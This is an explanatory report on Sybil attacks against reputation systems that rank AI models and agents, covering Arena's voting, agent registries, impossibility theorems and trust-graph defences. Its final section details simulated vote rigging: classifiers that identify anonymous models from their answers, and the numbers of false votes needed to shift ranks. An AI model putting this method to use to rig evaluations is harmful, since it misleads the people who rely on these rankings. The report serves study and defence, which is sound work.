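# Sybil resistance for reputation systems that rank AI models and agents

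## How AI models and agents are ranked, and what a Sybil attack is

Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden, and picks the better answer. Arena uses millions of these choices to compute a score for each model, then publishes the models in order of score. People trust the ranking because it pools the judgments of many different people. If one person controls a thousand of the accounts, the ranking partly reflects what that person wanted it to show, and readers can't tell this from the scores.

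In a Sybil attack, one party gains undue influence over a system by acting through many identities it controls, each called a Sybil identity. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested the name in or before 2002, after *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. The problem is older than AI rankings and affects reputation systems in general, which collect feedback from a community and turn it into a public measure of whom or what to trust. eBay's seller ratings are an example. A reputation system is more vulnerable the more easily people can create identities, and more so if it accepts feedback from strangers nobody has vouched for and gives every identity the same weight.

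Rankings of AI models and agents use three main inputs. Arena uses pairwise votes, in which a user chooses the better of two answers from unnamed models. Agent registries, public lists that give AI agents an identifier, collect ratings from people or programs that have dealt with the agents. Stores and marketplaces often sort by downloads, installations or payments. In all three, someone has to decide what counts as a separate voter, customer or product.

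### One vote on Arena

The site opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, under a research group named LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, and took its present name, Arena, on 28 January 2026. The basic procedure has stayed close to the one described in its developers' 2024 paper, *Chatbot Arena*.

Users vote in what the site calls Battle Mode. The user types a prompt, and the site sends it to two models and shows both answers without the models' names. The user votes for one answer and only then sees which models wrote them. The site draws a new pair for the next prompt, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026.

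Hiding the models' names is the main protection against partisanship, since voters cannot favour a model they cannot identify. Only votes from this anonymous stage count toward the official rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. A separate mode lets users compare two models they pick by name, and those votes are used for research and do not affect the leaderboard. The protection fails if a voter can work out from the text which model wrote it. Researchers call this de-anonymisation and have simulated attacks that rely on it.

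Arena invites users to vote as often as they like, so one person with one account can already influence the ranking more than a casual visitor does. Extra accounts still matter, because a site can cap or screen its heaviest voters only if it can tell which votes come from the same source. Someone who spreads a thousand votes over two hundred accounts can avoid those checks, because each account looks like a casual visitor's.

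Voters also cannot choose which models they judge. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles include only public models. Public models normally have equal odds of appearing, with some adjustments. With a hundred models at equal odds, each would appear in about one battle in fifty, so someone trying to help a particular model has to go through many battles that don't include it. Arena lists a public model once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more.

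### From votes to scores

The site first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. In December 2023 it changed to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported. Most language models, unlike chess players, stay the same after release, and the site has the whole history of votes, so it can fit all the ratings at once and ignore the order of the votes.

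The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model i a rating Ri and ties ratings to votes through one formula:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

That month, LMSYS published ratings of 1217 for GPT-4-Turbo and 1153 for an earlier GPT-4 version. The exponent is (1153 − 1217)/400 = −0.16, and 10^−0.16 is about 0.69. The probability is 1/(1 + 0.69), or about 0.59, so the formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo will win about 59 of every 100 votes between them, counting a tie as half a win for each. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 91% chance. Only the gap between two ratings affects the prediction. Arena stretches and shifts the numbers to resemble chess ratings, which it describes as purely cosmetic.

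In practice the votes are known and the ratings are not, so the software works backwards and looks for the ratings under which the recorded votes are most probable (the "maximum likelihood" estimate). In the plain version of the model this comes down to a balance that must hold for every AI model i:

Σj nij · P(i beats j) = wi

Here nij is the number of votes between i and j, and wi is the total number of votes i won. The left side is the number of wins the ratings predict for i, and the right side is its actual number of wins. One more vote for i raises the right side by one, so i's rating has to rise relative to its opponents' until the two sides are equal again.

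This equation does not account for who cast a vote or when. Unlike under Elo, a burst of late votes has no extra influence, but false votes also do not lose influence over time. Arena's current software adds refinements, including the reweighting that LMArena introduced for models with few battles and an optional correction for the style of an answer. These refinements adjust for the models and their answers, but do not check the voters.

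Models several places apart in the ranking can have nearly equal ratings. On the December 2023 list, the models in third to seventh place had ratings from 1118 down to 1102. By the formula, the third-placed model would win only about 52% of its votes against the seventh. Suppose two models have split 1,000 votes evenly, and someone adds 50 false votes for one of them. The tally becomes 550 to 500, and the fitted gap goes from zero to 400 × log10(550/500), or about 17 points, which is roughly the gap between third and seventh place. A real attack would be harder, because the chosen model has to turn up, the attacker has to recognise it, and the votes have to pass the site's filters.

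Since November 2025, Arena has shown each model's rank together with a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst place the model could hold given the confidence intervals around all the scores. Arena defines the best place as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. Two models with overlapping spreads count as tied. This is a sensible guard against reading too much into a three-point lead, but the intervals measure random variation among honest votes. They don't account for false votes that all push the same way, which move the score and, by adding to the number of votes, also tend to narrow the interval around it.

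### Ratings in agent registries, and counts of use

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or a payment account. People who hire an unfamiliar agent, either directly or through their own agent, need some record of how it has behaved. Agent registries are meant to supply that record. Several run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together without a central owner. One published standard for such registries, ERC-8004, comes from the Ethereum blockchain.

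Four blockchain terms recur in the evidence. A wallet address is a string of characters that works as an account. Whoever holds the matching secret key can send money and sign statements from it, and anyone can generate any number of addresses for free. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs as written whenever someone sends it a transaction, and a registry of this kind is a set of smart contracts. A transaction fee is what the network charges to record a transaction, even one that only leaves a rating. Finally, x402 is a method of paying inside a web request. The server replies with a price and the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and the client repeats its request with a signed payment attached.

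A registry rating is easier to manipulate than an Arena vote. The rater chooses which agent to rate, so an attacker does not have to wait for the right pair to appear or guess hidden names. The attacker still has to pay. If each rating costs a fee f, then n false ratings cost at least n × f, plus the cost of funding the addresses that send them. Attack cost, the least an attacker must spend to move a ranking by a stated amount, therefore depends heavily on fees, and on a cheap network f may be a fraction of a cent.

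Usage counts can be inflated, even though they seem to record what people did rather than what they said. A download counter records requests to a server, and one script can send as many requests as its owner likes. Payments are better evidence if the money really changes hands. When the same party owns both the paying and receiving addresses, it gets the money back and spends only the transaction fee. A hundred x402 payments to an agent could come from a hundred customers or from the agent's owner repeatedly sending the same small sum between their own addresses.

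### Fake voters, duplicate entries and whitewashing

Sybil attacks on rankings take three forms, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

The most familiar form of Sybil attack uses fake voters. One party controls many of the accounts or addresses that rate models and agents, and uses them to raise its own product's ranking or lower a competitor's. The fake voters would appear as extra visitors on Arena, extra wallet addresses that leave ratings in a registry, or extra downloads or reviews in a store.

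With duplicate entries, the extra identities belong to the things being ranked. A party enters several versions of one model or agent under separate names. It may then fill several places in a list of search results, or keep the version that scored best and drop the rest. The second tactic works even when every voter is honest, because scores depend partly on luck and the best of ten will on average overstate how good the model is. Arena openly allows something close to this. Companies may test several variants of an unreleased model, each under its own anonymous label, and receive the results privately. By April 2025 the site had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models. To limit the effect, Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in after its public release. It is debatable whether testing within the rules counts as an attack,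 but it still gives one party more chances at a high score than a competitor who enters once.

In whitewashing, a party with a bad record abandons its identity and starts again under a new one. A large AI company would gain little from this, because its name is worth more to it than a clean record. But the operator of an unknown agent loses almost nothing by switching to a new wallet address. Whitewashing requires only one new identity at the right moment, so a system that looks for clusters of suspicious accounts can miss it completely.

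Vote rigging means casting votes to move a chosen model up or down instead of to report a preference. It doesn't require a Sybil attack, since a thousand real fans could do it with one account each. Automation is also distinct from Sybil attacks, because a bot with only one account is not a Sybil identity, and a person can create thirty Sybil identities by logging in to thirty accounts by hand. Sybil attacks are harder to identify among agents, because one company may have good reasons to run fifty agents with fifty addresses. The abuse starts when those agents pose as independent of one another and their agreement is taken for the opinion of fifty parties.

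### What a place on Arena's leaderboard is worth

Arena had collected about 130,000 votes by December 2023 and more than 3 million by April 2025. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* (June 2026) that it had passed 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with more than 10 million visitors a month. The same announcement gave annualised revenue of over $100 million. This revenue comes from a paid evaluation service that Arena opened in September 2025 for businesses, developers and AI companies. Some of Arena's customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks.

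LMArena announced a $150 million funding round in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. In October, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led another round of $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Alongside that round, the company introduced an Alignment Index, which extends its rankings from how useful a model is to how far it departs from human values in use.

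These sums show why a company might want a higher ranking. To get one, an attacker has to outweigh only the votes that affect one model on one leaderboard, and for a new model there can be little more than a thousand of them. The total of 82 million votes is spread over years, hundreds of models and separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web development and other tasks.

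## What theory proves about free identities and trust graphs

A site has to know which accounts belong to one party before it can limit that party's influence. Computer scientists and economists have studied since about 2000 how far this is possible when identities are free, and many of their results are impossibility proofs. These proofs depend on assumptions, only some of which closely fit AI leaderboards and agent registries.

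### Telling strangers apart without an authority

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines what a computer can learn about strangers on a network from their messages alone. It assumes conditions that favor the defender, in which every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and everyone can sign messages with a secret key. Signatures can prove that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that two keys have different holders, because anyone can generate a second key.

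If no outside agency vouches for anyone, the receiver can tell whether two strangers are separate parties only by setting a task that one party could not do alone. It might ask both to solve a hard computational puzzle or store a large amount of random data at the same time. Douceur proved four limits on this approach.

The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with fifty times that participant's computing power can pass as fifty participants. The tests also have to be simultaneous. Otherwise one machine can reuse the same resources to pass any number of tests in turn, each under a new name.

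The other two limits apply when the receiver also accepts any newcomer vouched for by q accepted identities. First, attackers who together get q identities accepted can then vouch for as many more as they like. Second, if the honest participants run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of q participants in turn. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 50, that gives the attacker 20 identities.

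Doing without an authority therefore requires that all participants have nearly equal resources, that everyone tests everyone at the same time, and that the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network, and they look no more realistic for a public website. But the first limit also gives some reason for hope, because if the tests are simultaneous, an attacker needs more resources to support more identities, even though the receiver cannot count people.

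Many systems implicitly rely on an authority. A site that allows one vote per internet address depends on the organisations that assign addresses, and Douceur warned that changes those organisations make for unrelated reasons can undermine the site's security. His example was a storage system that assumed addresses were centrally allocated, an assumption that a planned privacy feature of the newer internet addresses would weaken. Later researchers often relied on an explicit authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by approach, and about half of them either recommended certification or described the problem without offering a solution.

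### Why newcomers have to start low

Whitewashing needs only one identity at a time, so it would still be possible even with a perfect check that nobody holds two at once. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) therefore models whitewashing separately from phantom feedback by fake accounts. The basic theory of whitewashing comes from *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001).

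In each round of the model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each player chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two cheaters get nothing. A cheater who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see every name's full record, but a player can take a new name at any time for free. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good, and new players replace them.

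If names were permanent, full cooperation would be stable, because the others could punish a cheat in the next round. With free names, the cheat collects 2 points, drops the name and returns as a newcomer whom everyone treats well. In theory, players can prevent this with a harsher threat, that everyone will cheat forever once anybody cheats. But then a single vandal, or one player who presses the wrong key, ends cooperation for everyone permanently, and in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

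Friedman and Resnick found that a less pleasant arrangement survives mistakes. Newcomers "pay their dues": they cooperate with established players, who cheat them part of the time. A good name is then worth keeping, because a player who drops it has to pay dues again. If α is 0.1, so that players stay for ten rounds on average, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings to make whitewashing unprofitable. The average payoff per round is then approximately

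1 − α/(2 − α)

or about 0.947 for α = 0.1, against 1 with permanent names. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better, provided that the population is large, mistakes are rare but never absent, and α is below 0.3.

The proof first shows that established players must on average do better than newcomers, by enough that nobody wants to cheat and start again. It then shows that the least wasteful way to create that gap is for established players to cheat newcomers, because part of what a newcomer loses goes to the other player. If newcomers instead began with small, low-value dealings among themselves, the loss would benefit nobody.

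The 5% figure is specific to this game and is little guide to any real registry, but the need to put newcomers at a disadvantage is more general. Suppose a registry starts each new agent at a neutral score and subtracts points for complaints. Any agent that falls below neutral is then better off registering again. To prevent this, the registry has to rank unknown agents no higher than agents with bad records, which penalizes honest new agents.

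An entry fee can replace the dues, but it works badly when some participants are much richer than others. Friedman and Resnick consider a wealthy player who feels the loss of money only a hundredth as strongly as a poor one. Cheating once gains 1 point, so the fee must reduce the wealthy player's payoff by at least about 1 point, which means reducing the poor player's by 100. With α = 0.1, a player can expect about 10 points from a lifetime of cooperation, so the poor stay out. Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that issues each person a single irreplaceable pseudonym for each community, an early form of proof of personhood. This restores full cooperation apart from mistakes, but it requires an authority, which the strangers in Douceur's model did not have.

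### Voting when extra votes are free, and when they cost something

The theoretical results are even more restrictive for voting. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Vincent Conitzer, 2008) studies which voting rules leave nobody a reason to vote twice. For two options, A and B, assume that only the number of votes for each matters, and let p(a, b) be the probability that A wins when A gets a votes and B gets b.

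Extra votes must never help the person who casts them. So once A has one supporter, another vote for A must not raise p. People should also never do worse by voting than by staying at home, so another vote for A must not lower p either. Together, these demands mean that p stays exactly the same as A goes from one vote to a thousand. The same reasoning applies to B. It follows that

p(1000, 1) = p(1, 1)

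and if the rule favours neither option, this probability is one half. A thousand votes against one lead to a coin toss, and the votes decide the result only when they are unanimous. With more options the best possible rule is hardly better. It draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if the voters disagree.

No useful leaderboard works like this. Every additional vote in a Bradley–Terry fit moves a rating, so a leaderboard that uses one cannot be Sybil-proof if voters know which models they are voting for. Arena is exempt from the theorem only as long as voters do not recognise the unnamed models.

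In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (2008), Liad Wagman and Conitzer also studied voting in which each extra vote has a cost. Suppose a win is worth 1 to every voter, the first vote is free and each further vote costs c. A voter gains nothing by casting an extra vote if it raises the chance of winning by no more than c. With c = 0.01, option A's chance of winning can rise by one percentage point per vote, from 50% at a tie to 100% at a lead of 50 votes. In a very large electorate, the winner's lead is nearly always larger than that. Wagman and Conitzer proved that under the best such rule for two options, the probability that the majority gets its choice approaches 1 as the electorate grows.

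This encouraging result depends on voters acting alone. If 1,000 supporters of A split the cost of an extra vote, each pays only c/1,000, so to deter them the rule can let each vote raise A's chance of winning by at most that amount. Wagman and Conitzer found that the majority's probability of winning then stays relatively low even in a large electorate. An AI company with a model on the list is more like this group than a lone voter, because a higher place may be worth thousands of times the price of a vote to it.

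### The copy-the-graph argument

A vote count doesn't show who trusts whom. A system could instead use a trust graph, a network whose links record how much one participant trusts, vouches for or has paid another. A thousand accounts that praise only each other form an unusual, isolated cluster in such a graph, so it seems that a well-designed formula should be able to discount them.

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones that rank everybody equal. A reputation function takes a trust graph and gives every participant a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, so that renaming the participants doesn't change anyone's score. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, as an example.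 A plain count of ratings or customers is also symmetric.

The argument goes as follows.

1. Take a trust graph of 500 agents in which agent M has a lower score than agent W.
2. M's owner creates 500 new identities, one for each agent in the graph, and links them to one another in exactly the pattern of the originals.
3. The enlarged graph consists of two identical halves. Swapping every agent with its copy leaves the pattern of links unchanged, so a symmetric function must give each agent and its copy the same score.
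4. The copy of W therefore scores exactly as high as W. M's owner controls that copy, and so has gone from a place below W to a tie with W.

These steps hold however complicated the function is, and whether or not its designer keeps it secret. According to Loiseau, the theorem holds even if the attacker can add only one identity.

Two practical matters limit the result. First, in step 2 the attacker has to create all the links as well as the identities. Links are free if they are only statements of trust, but if each one needs a recorded payment, the attacker pays a fee on every link. Second, the theorem covers only scores computed from the graph alone. A system that also uses account age can distinguish the copy from the original because the copy is younger, though an attacker can reduce that advantage by waiting.

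### How a cut limits the attacker

The copying trick fails if scores are computed from a particular observer's position. Suppose a buyer in the original half of the graph computes how much trust flows from the buyer to each agent. The attacker can copy the buyer, but the real buyer has no links into the copied half, so no agent there receives any trust. To gain trust, the attacker needs links from honest participants, usually called attack links, which the attacker cannot create alone.

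Maximum flow quantifies this idea. Each link has a capacity, like a pipe, and an agent's score is the most that can flow from the observer to that agent. By the maximum-flow theorem, this score equals the capacity of the smallest cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total capacity whose removal separates the observer from the agent.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a design for approving payments between AI agents, gives an example with two honest participants and an attacker who has four Sybil identities. Two links, each with a capacity of 10, lead from the honest participants to the attacker's identities. The attacker has set the capacities of the links among those identities to 1,000. Every path from an honest participant to any of the attacker's identities must cross one of the two links from the honest side, so the total flow into them is at most 20. The limit would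 still be 20 if the attacker added 10,000 identities and a million links among them.

A limit that applies to each identity separately does not limit their combined score. If the observer computes a fresh flow to one identity at a time, B's first Sybil can score 20, and so can the second and the ten-thousandth, so the total grows without end. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) makes this point against maximum flow as a general defence. On a ranked list, the attacker could fill the first page with duplicate entries that all have the same respectable score. To prevent that, the identities have to draw on one shared supply, so that trust used for the first is no longer available for the second.

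A limit on scores also does not guarantee a fair ranking. According to Loiseau's slides, maximum flow is Sybil-proof for scores but not for ranks, while Stannat and colleagues describe it as Sybil-proof for both. The disagreement seems to come from what the attacker may do besides creating Sybils, such as withdrawing trust. Suppose an observer trusts V with capacity 4 and U with capacity 2, and V and U trust W with those same capacities. W's score is 6 and V's is 4. If V withdraws its trust in W, W's score falls to 2, so V ranks higher without changing its own score or creating a Sybil.

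The PathRank method avoids this problem. It ranks participants by the shortest path from the observer, with stronger trust counting as a shorter link. Anyone whose shortest path runs through V is already further away than V, so V gains no places by cutting the link. Loiseau lists PathRank as Sybil-proof for both scores and ranks. But it considers only the best path, so ten independent recommendations count for no more than the best one.

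Calculating scores from an observer's point of view does not remove every impossibility either. Stannat and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sven Seuken and David Parkes about networks in which agents do work for each other. Seuken and Parkes assumed that an agent earns some credit for any contribution that a chain of work connects to the observer, that inactive agents do not affect anyone's score, and that scores do not depend on agents' names. Suppose agent J has worked for the observer, and a stranger K earns the observer's help by doing enough work for J. J can create a Sybil identity and report that the Sybil did the same work for J. Since scores do not depend on names, the Sybil earns the same credit as K for work it never did.

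Seuken and Parkes concluded that such attacks let the attacker gain without contributing anything. Stannat and colleagues objected that J had done work for the observer at the start, and Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. Once that work is counted, the original impossibility no longer holds, although narrower versions of it do. Stannat and colleagues propose a weaker goal, that the ratio of the attacker's gain to its honest contribution should stay finite however many identities it adds. This goal, Sybil resistance rather than Sybil-proofness, is probably more useful for a marketplace, where an attack that costs more than it earns is not worth preventing completely.

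### From theorems to working systems

EigenTrust, from 2003, is one of the best-known reputation algorithms. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it to reduce downloads of fake files in file-sharing networks. It gives each peer, meaning each participating computer, one global score based on its history of uploads. Peers first rate those they have dealt with, and the software scales each peer's ratings so that they add up to 1. It then repeats the update

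t ← (1 − a)·Cᵀt + a·p

until the scores settle. Here t is the list of scores, C holds the scaled ratings, and p divides a fixed share of trust among a few peers chosen in advance as trustworthy, the seeds. The constant a is the weight of the seeds.

In EigenTrust, a peer's score is the share of time spent there by a walker who follows ratings from peer to peer and, with probability a at each step, jumps back to a seed. Sybil identities that rate only each other can trap the walker only until the next jump. If a fraction x of all the walker's steps cross from honest peers into the attacker's region, the region's total score is at most x/a. With a = 0.15, fake ratings can multiply the trust that honest peers gave the attacker by nearly seven. EigenTrust with honest seeds is therefore Sybil-resistant but not Sybil-proof. Stannat and colleagues point out that one Sybil identity with very heavy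 links to and from the attacker is enough for a profitable attack on personalised PageRank, which works in much the same way.

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) also use random walks, but to decide whether to accept an identity at all. They assume that links represent real human relationships, and that an attacker can invent accounts much more easily than it can make friends. In a social network with a million links, ten of which lead to the attacker, a walk of 20 random steps from an honest user crosses one of those ten links only about once in 10,000 tries. Walks from two honest users mostly stay among honest users, and they tend to meet if they are long enough or if there are enough of them. In both systems, an honest user accepts a stranger only if their walks meet.

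Sybil identities can still get in over the attack links. Both systems limit their number by making every participant forward walks by a fixed table, so that two walks arriving over the same link continue along the same route. Thousands of Sybil identities behind one attack link then share the few routes that the link can carry. In a network of n users, SybilGuard admits on the order of √n·log n Sybil identities per attack link, and SybilLimit reduces this to the order of log n. With a million users, SybilLimit still allows about 10 to 30 false votes per attack link.

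SumUp applies maximum flow to voting and reduces the figure to about one false vote per attack link. It distributes capacity outward from a vote collector at the centre of a trust graph, with the total roughly equal to the expected number of votes. Links near the collector get larger capacities, and distant ones usually get 1. A vote counts only if it can claim an unused path to the collector, so all Sybil voters behind an attack link compete for that link's capacity. Computing a separate flow for each identity does not impose this shared limit. SumUp also reduces the voting power of participants whose votes repeatedly turn out to be malicious. The guarantee weakens if an attacker gets a link close to the collector, where capacities are larger.

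Bazaar applies the same idea to online marketplaces. Past purchases create links between buyers and sellers. Before a new purchase, the software checks whether the maximum flow between the two parties is at least the price. If it is, the purchase temporarily reserves that much capacity, and a later report of fraud permanently removes it. A seller who cheats through a ring of fake customers can therefore steal only about as much as honest customers have already entrusted to the ring.

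A test for safe purchases does not by itself rank providers, though. In *Anduin*, a proposal for rating AI service providers from payment records, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note that many candidates can reach the same maximum flow, which leaves the buyer with a long list of ties. The features that stop an attacker from exceeding the limit also hide differences between honest providers above it.

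### Whether real networks fit the models

The schemes based on social networks use quite different algorithms, but they all effectively detect the local community around a trusted starting point, which is the group of participants more densely linked to each other than to everyone else. They treat participants inside the community as honest and trust those further out less. This works if the honest users form one well-connected region and only a few links connect it to the Sybil identities.

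Several measurements found that real social networks instead contain many tightly knit communities with rather loose connections between them. An honest user in a distant community can then look much like a Sybil identity, since few paths lead from the observer to either. This structure also helps an attacker who chooses targets carefully, because a few links into the observer's own community can be more useful than many links elsewhere. The scheme will then accept the attacker's accounts before it accepts honest users in distant communities.

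Alvisi and colleagues respond with a narrower goal in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*. Their method gives an observer a limited list of accounts to accept with a provable guarantee, rather than classifying everyone on the network as honest or fake. The amount of computation depends on the length of the list, not the size of the network. They acknowledge that a considerable gap remains between the theory's assumptions and real networks. A ranking that used such a list would be protected against fake voters, but it would also exclude most real ones.

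The most damaging evidence comes from *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), in which Zhi Yang, Christo Wilson and colleagues studied fake accounts on Renren, then a large Chinese social network. They used the company's records of known fake accounts to build detectors, which caught more than 100,000 others. They studied these together with 560,000 that Renren had caught earlier. About four in five had no link to any other fake account. Many of the rest belonged to one large connected group, but most of the links between fake accounts seemed accidental, judging by when they appeared. The accounts had mainly made friends with ordinary users, much as real people do.

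The sample could understate how many clusters existed, because a detector trained on fake accounts that send many friend requests may overlook ones that befriend only each other. Spammers want an audience, whereas someone who creates accounts to vote may not need friends. Even so, defences such as SybilGuard require attack links to be rare, and hundreds of thousands of accounts had obtained them on one site.

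These findings do not refute the theorem about cuts. If 100,000 fake accounts each get ten honest users to accept them, and each link has a capacity of 1, the theorem still limits the attacker's influence, but only to a million. Some later designs allow for part of the population befriending anybody, and require only that most honest users are hard to fool. This assumption is easier to believe, although somebody still has to check it for each network.

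For AI rankings, it is also unclear where the trust graph would come from. Arena's visitors do not vouch for one another, so SumUp could not work there unless the site began collecting trust links between them. Payments between agents form a graph, but a payment is weaker evidence of trust than a friendship. An attacker who sells a cheap, good service for a month will collect thousands of links from honest buyers.

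### Whose trust counts

To get the protection of a cut, a reputation system has to compute scores from a starting point in the trust graph. If each user is the starting point, two buyers can look up the same agent and see different but correct scores. That may suit a program choosing a supplier for one customer, but it does not produce a leaderboard that a journalist or regulator can cite, and a new user with no links gets no scores.

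*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system with a strong guarantee of correctness under "extremely pessimistic" assumptions. So despite the impossibility theorems, a system can still offer useful guarantees if it isn't required to produce a single symmetric ranking in which extra identities never help.

The alternative is to pick a few seeds and publish the scores as seen from them. EigenTrust does this with its chosen peers, and AgentValve assumes a set of honest "TrustRoots" from which the first trust flows. Everyone then sees the same list, but the list depends on which seeds were picked. Seeds drawn from the customers of three large AI companies will favour products those customers already use, and a good agent from a country where no seed has any contacts will start with a score near zero. Whoever picks the seeds is an authority in Douceur's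 sense. This authority makes fewer decisions than one that certifies every voter, but each decision has more influence. A party that wants a higher rank can try to become a seed, or to win the trust of one, instead of creating accounts.

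## Simulated vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Conitzer's theorem about voting twice applies to Arena only if voters can tell which models they are judging. In 2024, when the site was still called Chatbot Arena, three research groups independently tested this, and each found that a fairly simple program usually recognises a model from its answers. They then estimated how many false votes an attacker would need to change the ranking. They did almost all of this offline, by adding or altering votes in copies of the site's records, so the real leaderboard did not change.

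### Recognising a model from its answer

The easiest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask its name. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tried this on 22 models. It often worked, although most models gave only a family name such as "Llama". Asking is of little use on Arena because the site discards votes when an answer reveals a model's name.

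The group, which included Arena's own developers, then trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples, to tell whether an answer came from a given model. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 200 questions in eight categories. For each question and model, they took 100 answers, half of them from that model, trained a classifier on 80 and tested it on the other 20. The classifier used only the number of times each word occurred. On ordinary English questions, it sorted 92% to 96% of answers correctly for the seven models they reported in detail, where guessing would get 50%. Using only the total number of words in each answer gave 67% to 78%. With the best type of question, accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. Collecting all the answers cost at most $440.

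This test is easier than the real task because half the test answers came from the target model. If each of 129 models is equally likely to be chosen, the target appears in about one battle in 65. If the classifier wrongly reports the target in 5% of the other battles, it gives about three false alarms for every correct identification. These false alarms waste votes but do little harm to the attack, since a vote for the wrong model barely affects the target.

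A model's developer has an advantage in recognising the model's answers, because it can compute how likely the model was to write each word. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested this method on three models. It recognised 91% to 100% of their answers and rejected 87% to 90% of the answers from other models.

Some attacks require identifying both models in a battle, which is harder than identifying one. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to tell 25 models apart. On new questions, it identified the right model about 79% of the time. They also collected 360 answers from three models through Arena's mode for comparing named models, and the classifier identified the right model for 328 of them.

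Later models are still recognisable. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) had classifiers tell a target model's answer from another model's. On questions from Arena, classifiers based on word counts were right 71% of the time for GPT-4o, 85% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small language model that they trained for the task reached 91%, 95% and 100%. The lower figures for word counts don't necessarily mean that newer models are harder to recognise, because Huang, Nasr and colleagues fitted a separate classifier to every question, whereas Cho and Kim used one per model for all questions. Image models also leave recognisable traces, according to *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026).

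### Votes and interactions

Huang, Nasr and colleagues ran their simulation on 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker submits a question, receives answers from two randomly drawn models, and uses a classifier that is right 95% of the time to check whether either answer came from the target model. If the classifier detects the target, the attacker votes for it to raise its rank or against it to lower its rank. Otherwise the attacker moves on without voting. The researchers refitted all the ratings after every 1,000 questions and checked whether the target had reached the desired rank.

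In the simulation, an interaction is any question the attacker submits, and a vote is a choice the attacker casts. An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro was in second place with 20,071 existing votes, and moving it to first took the attacker 696 votes and 45,000 interactions. The table lists this result and several others from the same simulation.

| Model | Votes on record | Move | False votes | Interactions |
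|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 14,514 | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2,443 | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

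The published count of 696 votes is probably too low because it seems to leave out votes cast on false alarms. If all 129 models were equally likely to appear, the Gemini model would be in about 698 of the attacker's 45,000 battles (45,000 × 2/129), which almost exactly matches the published count. A 5% error rate would add about 2,200 votes on false alarms, bringing the attacker's total to nearly 2,900.

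Whether the number of votes or questions matters more depends on which one the site caps. Someone who asks 45,000 questions and votes on only a few per cent of the answers would also look odd. The attacker can avoid this by voting at random or for a tie in the battles they would otherwise skip. In the simulation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from fifth to first, these methods took 192,000 to 196,000 interactions, slightly fewer than abstaining.

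A better classifier would help only a little. Moving LLaMA-13B up 50 places took 1,246 votes with perfect identification and 1,383 with 90% accuracy.

### How far a false vote moves a rating

A short calculation gives the approximate size of these effects. Suppose a model has w wins and l losses against opponents of about its own strength. The Bradley–Terry model then puts the log-odds of its winning at ln(w/l). If someone adds k false wins, the log-odds rise by

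ln((w + k)/l) − ln(w/l) = ln(1 + k/w) ≈ k/w

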